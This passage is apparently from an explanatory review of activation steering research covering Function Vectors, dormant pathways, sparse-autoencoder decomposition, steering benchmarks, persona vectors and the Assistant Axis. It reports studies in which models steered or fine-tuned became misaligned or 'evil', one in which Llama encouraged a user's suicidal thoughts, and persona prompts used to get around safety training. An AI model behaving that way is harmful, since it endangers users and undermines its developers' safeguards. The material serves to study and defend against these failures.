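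At full strength, the Function Vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Neither natural-sized edit had much effect. The vectors therefore worked by moving the activation much further than the correct prompt would have moved it.

The last row helps explain why the Llama vector passed the specificity test, outperforming every comparison direction, and the Qwen vector did not. In Qwen, the natural difference works about as well as the Function Vector when enlarged enough, whereas in Llama the enlarged natural difference pushes slightly in the wrong direction. The more specific vector therefore looks less like an exaggerated version of the natural change, so passing a specificity test doesn't show that a vector is natural.

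These results are weaker evidence against Function Vectors than they appear, because the choice of layer made a match unlikely. Shih and colleagues added the vectors after blocks 7 and 8 but built them from heads in later layers, so the natural activation at block 7 can't yet contain those heads' output. Replacing the activation of one token also leaves the shuffled examples in place at all the earlier tokens, where later layers can still use them. The reference value of 1 is also a demanding standard, since it comes from patching every remaining layer, including the last, from which the model computes its answer.

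The experiment rules out the simple account that steering restores the model's normal state at the place where the researcher adds the vector. It leaves open whether the vector resembles a state at another layer or one spread over several tokens. Two cases are also too few to show how often this happens. Shih and colleagues chose each task, layer and strength because steering worked well there, and the tasks differ between the models, so the contrast may not hold for Qwen and Llama in general. They didn't test vectors for traits such as sycophancy.

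They also tested whether the vector causes a lasting change. They added it at the usual layer, let the model process it for several layers, and then subtracted it. If the model had turned the vector into a separate representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, across four tasks, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

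An edit can be unnatural in ways other than its size. In the models that place the days of the week on a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, where no day lies, even though both its endpoints are natural. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) contrasts straight-line steering with a method that moves along the curved surface on which the natural activations lie.

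### The dispute over dormant pathways

An edit whose size is taken from natural activations can still work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is 2 times the second value plus the third. The first value doesn't affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

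If we patch values from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as in the run with input 5, although the third value is unchanged. The size of the patch depends on the first value, which differs between the runs, and its effect on the output comes from the second value, which the patch raises from 0 to 2. Patching either of these values alone would not change the output.

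"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the milk to" with "Mary". The paper uses *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it has the intended effect, here switching the model to the wrong name. The search was run inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. This MLP computes 3,072 values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the space of those values have no effect on anything later.

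Patching along the direction reduced the model's lead for the correct name by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output shrank that reduction to 13.5%. Replacing all of the MLP's values increased the lead by 8%. An effective direction existed even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so finding one is no evidence that the MLP learned anything about names.

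A direction in the residual stream did much better. It reduced the lead by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name, and it still reduced the lead by 127.5% after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer because everything that earlier layers write at a token position passes through it. They also found no direction there that all the later components ignore. This makes a dormant pathway less likely, though not impossible, in contrastive activation addition, which works on the residual stream.

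Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" for these results in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for illusions also classifies genuine directions as illusions. For example, the third hidden value is the genuine route in the tiny network. But when the part of its direction that can't affect the output is removed, patching along the rest brings the output in the example above to only 1.8 instead of 5.

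That calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at length 0.45, but the patching formula requires length 1. Restoring the length makes the output 5 again, and the same happens with the supposedly illusory direction. The tiny network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and every other direction reduces to that one. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the test can distinguish genuine routes from dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the two directions.

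The two teams also disagree about what counts as success. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they reran the names task, with about 70% of answers changed by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP. They interpret the low MLP rate as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a drop in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the model's lead without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a single one that removes nearly half of the lead is important. Wu and colleagues are more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction could easily fit that pair and nothing else.

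Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later co-wrote *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a plain mean difference can also use a silent pathway. The paper builds a small network that sorts activations into class A or class B. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it outputs zero for all four activations.

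The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone changes the network's answer to A. Adding the same vector to the second B activation also changes the answer to A, but through a unit that is active for real members of class A. The same vector, without rescaling, can thus work through the normal mechanism on one input and an abnormal one on another. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to control the network may not care which unit changed the answer.

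It is harder to determine how often this happens in real models, because nobody can see directly which edits succeed through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an edit pushed later computation outside its usual state. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to check which edits had depended on them.

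Optimised directions worked through these planted pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the pathways pushed individual units beyond their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. Checking whether the edited activation looked natural didn't help identify these successes, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Oversized edits could also succeed through the pathways. Liu and Chen found directions in the original models, then added pathways and applied the directions at up to four times the natural size. In the two Pythia models, 39 to 63% of the successes on the same task then came mainly from the pathways.

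Results for the unmodified models were more reassuring. At strengths up to five times the natural difference, at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference edits relied heavily on units outside their normal range. For all the standard edits, the figure was at most 0.8%. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when it was forced to avoid the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task then looked suspicious, though Liu and Chen can't confirm that they used a wrong route.

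In the models with planted pathways, the method detected 80 to 94% of the successes that came through the wrong route when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It also doesn't cover routes through attention.

So the problem that Makelov and colleagues described can occur, and a search that optimises for the output is especially likely to find a dormant pathway if one exists. The low rates in unmodified models support Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the problem is, but only for simple word choices and the kind of pathway that the method can detect. Liu and Chen's mean-difference edits were also much smaller, relative to the natural change, than the Function Vectors that Shih and colleagues used. It remains unknown whether large vectors for character traits rely on such pathways.

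### Decomposing a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder

A researcher might try to interpret a steering vector directly instead of studying its effects. The vector has the same number of entries as an activation, so the researcher can feed it to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and see which of the SAE's directions, or *features*, activate. In GPT-2-XL, Conmy and colleagues found that some of the resulting features seemed relevant to the steered behaviour and others did not.

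Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why the output can mislead. They built a CAA vector for corrigibility in Gemma 2, using the version with 2 billion weights, and ran it through a publicly available SAE. They then ran a vector of zeros through the same SAE. Four of the five strongest features were the same:

| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
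|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The SAE computes each feature's strength by multiplying the input by a set of weights, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. The constants suit ordinary activations, which share some components regardless of the prompt. For feature 4888, these components contribute a large negative amount, and a constant of 86.2 roughly cancels it, so the feature is usually near zero. Subtracting one activation from another to make a steering vector removes the shared components, but the SAE still adds the constant, so the feature looks strongly active even though the vector has little to do with it. Scaling the vector to the length of a normal activation doesn't help, because scaling can't restore the components that were removed.

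SAEs also can't represent negative amounts of a feature, which differences between activations often contain. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour. The steering vector should reduce these features, but the SAE assigns zero to any feature that would need a negative value.

The SAE represents some negative amounts of one feature as positive amounts of another. Feature 14004 was active on the non-corrigible prompts, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of 14004, with a cosine of −0.82. The SAE therefore assigns the vector a positive amount of feature 3517. Someone who relied on this result would look for a concept that hardly occurs in the data.

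Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two activations in each pair separately and subtracting afterwards. If the SAE reconstructs both activations well, the constant part cancels and

a⁺ − a⁻ ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻) Wᵢ

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the amounts of feature i in the two activations and Wᵢ is its direction. Every input to the SAE is now an ordinary activation, and the differences can be negative. The method uses two imperfect reconstructions for each pair, so their errors may add up, and Mayne and colleagues left testing it to later work. They proposed checking whether a vector rebuilt from these differences steers the model in the same way as the original. That would show that the features account for the vector's effect, but the effect could still depend on a dormant pathway.

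## Surveys of many behaviours and what a failure to steer shows

Researchers seldom write about a vector that does nothing, so most of the vectors discussed so far steer well on at least one test. Surveys of many concepts, models or methods also record the failures. Some of these failures involve concepts that the model clearly represents, so a failure to steer doesn't alone show that the model lacks a representation of the concept.

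### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the survey with the most concepts. It covers two Gemma 2 models, with two layers in each and 500 concepts per layer. Another language model wrote texts containing each concept, and most methods learned from 144 labelled examples. In the detection test, a method must distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, including some that use a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model follows ordinary instructions while steered, and a judge grades each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any of them is low.

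| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both tests (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every kind of steering vector on average. The concepts tested came from automatic labels for SAE features. These labels tend to describe particular words and miss abstractions, so the scores may not apply to character traits.

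The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well. Suppose the first number in an activation is the amount of the concept plus some unrelated quantity, and the second is that quantity alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding the concept to a text changes only the first number, so the natural change is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also changes the unrelated quantity.

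The SAE results show an even clearer difference between detecting a concept and steering toward it. Choosing features by how well they detect the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features that correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering toward it.

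Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain the gap by distinguishing features that respond to the input from features that change the output. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens it would promote most if its direction went straight to the model's output. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The *output score* measures how much more likely the top token on the list becomes when they turn the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". In a sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, few scored high on both. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern.

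One layer-8 feature, for example, responds to the word "primary". Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. The model didn't write "primary", but it continued as if "primary" were the preceding word. This suggests that later layers use the feature, so scoring the text for the label would miss evidence for the use claim. By contrast, steering with a layer-22 feature for "hair", which had an input score of zero, produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

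Arad and colleagues then reran part of AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. In the larger model, this filtering raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They report a nearly threefold improvement, but they measure it against the published scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which are lower than the unfiltered scores from their rerun. The filtered averages also omit the concepts whose features Arad and colleagues discarded, while the published scores for other methods cover all concepts.

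### What predicts success

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work. They built CAA vectors for 36 behaviours at layer 13 of the smaller Llama 2, using 250 pairs each, and tested them on 500 questions. Steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

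One useful predictor was agreement, the average cosine between the individual pair differences and their mean. The other was how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the groups' average positions along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Behaviours with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer reversals.

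*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends this result to six models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor of steerability was the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups, which had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In a simulation with a known concept direction, the same ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. This supports the idea that steering works when the pairs recover the right direction. But the simulation assumes that such a direction exists, so it can't show what happens when a model encodes a concept in some other way.

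Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between separation and steering quality (a correlation of −0.045). They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and imitations of Marie Curie. The 95% confidence interval for 50 behaviours runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance doesn't explain the disagreement with the correlation of 0.76.

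More likely, they measured something else. Their separation is a raw difference, not divided by the spread within each group. Two groups whose averages are 10 apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 20, while groups only 2 apart hardly overlap if the standard deviation is 0.5. They also compared separation with the trait score after steering, not with the change that steering produced, so a trait the model already shows can look easy to steer. Their description of separation is also inconsistent: in one place it is a difference between activations, and in another a difference in trait scores. The null result is a good reason to distrust raw separation, but it is only weak evidence about d′ or agreement.

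### Results that don't carry over to other models

A method can also work in the model its inventors used and fail in others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion weights. One method, DoLa, compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer instead of adding a vector. It raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26% to 32%, made no difference to Llama 3 8B, and lowered Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44% to 39%.

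The other two methods were Function Vectors and *task vectors*, which replace an activation with one recorded on a prompt with worked examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating words. They compared each steered model's accuracy without examples in the prompt to the same model's accuracy with five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached half, or 90%, of the five-example accuracy.

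| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function Vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function Vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Many failures at the default settings therefore came from a poor choice of strength or attention heads. In Mistral 7B, for example, the vector for naming capital cities began to work only when it was built from 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. But a quarter of the combinations stayed below half even after the search, although the comparison accounts for what each model could do with examples.

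### How choosing the best setting inflates success

Da Silva and colleagues searched eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer, or 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. For each task they took the highest score on the 50 test words, and they describe their summary as optimistic. The best of many noisy scores is too high on average, because it tends to come from a setting that did well on those words partly by chance.

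Reporting only the best result from many layers and strengths can make a useless vector appear to work. For example, a vector might have no average effect at any of 32 layers and eight strengths, but shift the probability of the target answer on individual questions up or down with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 50 questions, the average shift has a standard error of 0.2/√50, or 0.028. The highest of 256 independent averages, one for each combination of layer and strength, is typically about 2.8 standard errors above zero, so the vector appears to raise the probability by about 8 percentage points. Results at neighbouring layers and strengths are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

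The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and report its score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the useless vector's expected effect returns to zero. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used five instructions per concept to choose among 14 strengths and five others to score the chosen strength. The choice is noisy with so few instructions, so the reported score may be somewhat below what the vector could achieve.

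*How Far Can You Steer?* uses separate questions for building vectors, choosing settings and testing them. The average gain was 0.125 on the questions used for choosing and 0.124 on the new ones, so selection barely inflated the effect. The limits on side effects held less reliably. Under a rule that allowed a loss of one percentage point on each of three ability benchmarks, 24 settings other than "no steering" initially passed. On new questions, 23 of them still steered the model, but only nine met the limit. The rule required statistical confidence that the loss was small, so some of the others may have failed for lack of data.

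*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also fixes one strength in advance, then applies three pass-or-fail tests of control, general ability and robustness to altered prompts. On refusal, CAA and Inference-Time Intervention both failed the control test in all four models reported. But both methods raised the probability of the refusing answer in every model. CAA, for example, raised it from 0.65 to 0.77 in the smaller Llama 2. The control test also requires a high final level and low variability, so a vector can affect the model and still be judged unfit for deployment.

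Their most consistent robustness failure came from prompts encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. All 16 scores for hallucination and refusal were between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give. The models may have been unable to understand the questions. The robustness measure compares the steered model with itself on ordinary prompts, so it can't distinguish a vector that stopped working from a model that couldn't understand the question.

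### What a failure rules out

For a vector to change behaviour in the intended way, the model must encode the concept along one direction at the chosen layer, the vector must match that direction, later layers must respond to it at the chosen strength, and the score must register the change. A failure to steer shows that at least one of these conditions was not met, but does not show which one.

The surveys are most useful for ruling out that the concept is absent. Bas and Novak compared steering with simply telling the same model what to be, on a scale from 0 to 100:

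| Behaviours | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A model that can imitate Marie Curie when asked has the relevant knowledge, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the low steering score. Bas and Novak suggest that steering adjusts dispositions but can't supply knowledge. That may be right, but they steered only at layer 15 and acknowledge that other layers might work better.

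If a probe can detect a concept in a model's activations, that is also evidence that a failure to steer doesn't mean the model lacks a representation of the concept. In AxBench, probes recognised concepts in new texts but worked badly as steering vectors. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so the activations may have held little more than information about which words were in the text.

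Braun reports that linear classifiers separated the two kinds of activations almost without overlap, even for behaviours that steered badly. He trained each classifier on 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and then plotted the same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the groups, even if the labels are random. The separation would need to hold on new examples to suggest that the information was present but not along the steering vector.

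Nonlinear encoding is harder to identify. Suppose a trait is present when activations are at (1, 0) or (0, 1) and absent when they are at (0, 0) or (1, 1). Both groups have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is zero and no linear classifier can separate them, even though the activations fully determine whether the trait is present. Braun interprets low agreement and overlapping groups as signs that a single direction is too simple for the behaviour, but pairs that bring out the trait inconsistently would produce the same signs. A nonlinear classifier that clearly beat a linear one on new examples would help distinguish these explanations.

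The evidence for bad extraction is mixed. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, the prompt format and the number of pairs don't seem to have been the problem, since all seven formats steered about equally well and most vectors had nearly stopped changing by 150 pairs. But every version used a mean difference at the same layer, so a flaw in that method would have affected them all. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference with the same training texts and layers, so much of the mean difference's shortfall came from how the vector was made. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds a problem in CAA vectors themselves. It identifies the directions in which small changes to the vector alter its effect most sharply, and steers with only the part of the vector along those directions. This part reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model,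 task and layer.

A wrong layer or strength is the easiest explanation to test, because a researcher can try others. Trying many settings makes a failure more informative, though it also makes an unverified success less convincing. The range of strengths matters too. AxBench scaled its 14 strengths by each vector's largest reading on the detection texts, so directions with small readings got weaker pushes. If a researcher covers a wide range of layers and strengths, tries several extraction methods and sensitive scores, and still finds no effect, the failure starts to count against the use claim for the directions tested. It wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept, because the model may encode it along an untested direction or in a form that no single vector can capture.

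## Persona vectors and the claim that models encode character traits

A *persona vector* is a steering vector built to capture a character trait, such as sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in a 2025 paper, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. They used the vectors both to steer models and to predict how further training would change a model's character. Few of the vectors discussed so far have been tested in this way. Later studies have raised a separate doubt about whether a trait such as risk-taking is a single thing inside a model.

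### From a trait description to a vector

The method needs only a trait's name and a short description of it. According to the newsletter report *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", and 40 neutral questions, for example about how to treat animals. The model under study answered each question ten times under each prompt.

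A language model then judges which answers show the trait. Sun and Zhang (2026) used much the same method in *Persona Vectors in Games*. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 0 to 100, and they kept a pair only if the answer under the trait prompt scored at least 50 and the other answer scored below 50. As with CAA, the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, but these are averaged over all the tokens of each answer. Using whole answers avoids the problem of answer letters, but the two groups now come from different prompts, which creates other problems.

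### Steering, monitoring and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues mainly studied three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent facts. Sun and Zhang built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B and had the model play the Dictator Game, in which it decides how much of $100 to give away. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3.

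Chen and colleagues tested monitoring with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They measured how far the model's activation lay along the persona vector before the model began to answer, and this measurement predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. Measuring before any answer exists is an improvement on CAA, whose vectors come from a model processing an answer that the experimenter supplied. But a prompt that asks for evil answers also contains words about evil, and the measurement may partly reflect those words.

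The remaining experiments involved *fine-tuning*, which is further training of the weights on a smaller dataset. Chen and colleagues built datasets that give a model bad traits. One of them contains only mistaken answers to maths questions, yet models trained on it became more evil and sycophantic and hallucinated more. To forecast such changes, they compared each training answer with the answer that the model would have given before training:

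P = (1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) · u

In this formula, bᵢ is the average activation over training answer i, aᵢ is the average over the model's own answer to the same prompt, and u is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If the training answer gives (3, 2, 2), the model's own answer gives (1, 1, 1), and the persona vector before scaling is (2, 1, 0), this example contributes 2.24. Training on a dataset with a large P should push the model toward the trait.

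These forecasts did well on the artificial datasets. Chen and colleagues also trained models on samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, choosing those with the highest readings, the lowest readings, or a random selection. Models trained on the high samples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random ones, and models trained on the low samples usually showed less. This held even after the researchers used a language model to remove every sample that openly showed the trait. Some of the samples with high readings looked harmless, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which had high readings for sycophancy.

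The vectors could also undo or prevent the changes. Subtracting a vector after fine-tuning reduced the bad trait but lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards limited the change with little or no loss on MMLU. Chen and colleagues compare this to a vaccine. The added vector supplies the shift that training would otherwise produce by changing the weights.

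### Why a predicted shift counts for more

A researcher with a frozen model could have built these vectors, steered with them, taken the readings before each answer and calculated P. Checking whether P was right required fine-tuning, as did the vaccine experiment.

A correct forecast is better evidence than successful steering because it doesn't involve pushing the model along v. When steering, the experimenter chooses the direction and strength of the push, and a large enough push may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The forecast uses readings from unsteered activations of ordinary size. Training can then change the weights in any way that fits the data, and the researchers measure the behaviour without steering. There would be no reason to expect a direction that worked only as an unnatural push to predict the result.

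The vaccine result is less informative than the forecast. Any vector that makes the training answers more likely reduces the pressure to change the weights, even if the unsteered model never uses that vector. The result therefore supports the control claim more than the use claim.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, studied *emergent misalignment*, the tendency of a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly in general. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose average activation had risen most. Amplifying one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team identified this direction from the effects of training, before steering with it and without using prompts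 about being evil.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, draw the boldest conclusion from these results. They argue that training on insecure code can't plausibly have taught a model malicious answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests, so the model must already have been able to produce them. On their account, fine-tuning made these answers accessible by shifting activations along a persona vector, which they call a "gateway feature". They also point out that if fine-tuning leads a model to add a constant αv to the residual stream, the change is the same one a steering experiment makes.

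The argument that the abilities existed beforehand is convincing, but it is less clear that a single direction elicits them. If fine-tuning is a form of steering, then its success, too, mainly shows that v is an efficient way to change the model, not that the unmodified model sets its own character by moving along v. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another possibility, *persona-model collapse*, in which harmful fine-tuning also degrades the model's whole repertoire of characters, making them less distinct from each other. A shift along the evil vector might then be one effect of this wider damage.

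Good forecasts don't require an internal direction either. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models showed a persona on the topics they were trained on and on new topics. After a standard transformation, the two rates often fell on a straight line, so behaviour in one domain predicted behaviour in another. This method needs an already fine-tuned model, whereas P is available before training. But a direction that only tends to accompany a trait could also give useful forecasts.

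Other attempts to connect training data with persona directions have had mixed results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that control misalignment in four open models. Turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced the features to recurring stories about villains and domination among a million web documents. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. So text can strongly activate a feature even if training on that text doesn't shift the model along it. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they compare answers with answers.

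*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two ways of teaching Qwen3.6-27B the same seven false facts. Each vector had perfectly separated new examples of its trait, but only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two training sets on every fact. The differences for evil and callousness each went the opposite way on three facts. The paper also notes that screening with persona vectors can detect only the traits its designers thought to include.

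### The Assistant Axis

Most persona vectors describe one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main differences among hundreds of characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers with no role-play, then averaged the middle-layer activations for each role, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

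Principal component analysis then found the directions along which these vectors vary most. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The leading component had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles fell in almost the same order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

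Lu and colleagues next checked where the model's ordinary answers fall. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, these answers were 0.03 from one end of the leading component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The researchers didn't use the ordinary answers to find the components, so this result is a discovery rather than a consequence of the method. The choice of roles still matters, because a list with fewer roles like "ghost" and more like "accountant" might have produced a different leading component.

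The *Assistant Axis* is a difference of means, the average activation over ordinary answers minus the average over the vectors for full role-play. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the leading component was above 0.71 in every model. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models take on assigned roles more completely. When Qwen was assigned the role of a debugger and asked its name, its reply normally identified it as a language model. With steering, the reply gave the name Alex Carter and described a developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

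The team also tracked activations along the axis in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. Activations stayed near the Assistant end when the model helped with coding and writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Llama eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues call this *persona drift*, but much of it may come from what users say as a conversation grows more intense, rather than from a gradual weakening of the persona. In their analysis, the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the Assistant Axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. *ContextEcho* (2026) judged drift from outputs alone in 23 models from ten organisations and found it in long coding sessions,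 where Lu and colleagues had seen little. Its sessions were much longer, and nobody knows whether those models moved along an Assistant Axis.

Distance from the Assistant is also an imperfect measure of harmfulness. When Qwen played a role and then received a harmful request, its position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon.

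To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which changes an activation only when it falls below a threshold τ along the axis:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v is (1, 0, 0) and τ is 3. The activation (1, 4, 2) becomes (3, 4, 2), while (5, 4, 2) stays the same. The researchers set τ close to the typical value for ordinary Assistant answers and capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

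Capping supports the use claim better than ordinary steering does, because it never moves the activation beyond a value the model often reaches by itself along the axis. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same scores they report, so the 60% is probably somewhat too high. Their main experiments also don't test a random direction for comparison, so it is unclear how much capping some other direction would have achieved.

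The axis may also combine many separate things. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B as the Assistant, as four assigned characters (including a dog and a factory robot) and as a story writer. They discarded features that disappeared when they reworded the instructions. Of the 196 that remained at the latest layer they studied, 36 affected tone, 42 introduced a theme such as animals or teaching, and only 2 brought out the Assistant. The assigned characters kept a core of the Assistant's features, but characters in stories did not. A model playing an assigned character is thus still partly the Assistant, and much of the difference between them is style and subject matter.

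### Whether a trait is one thing

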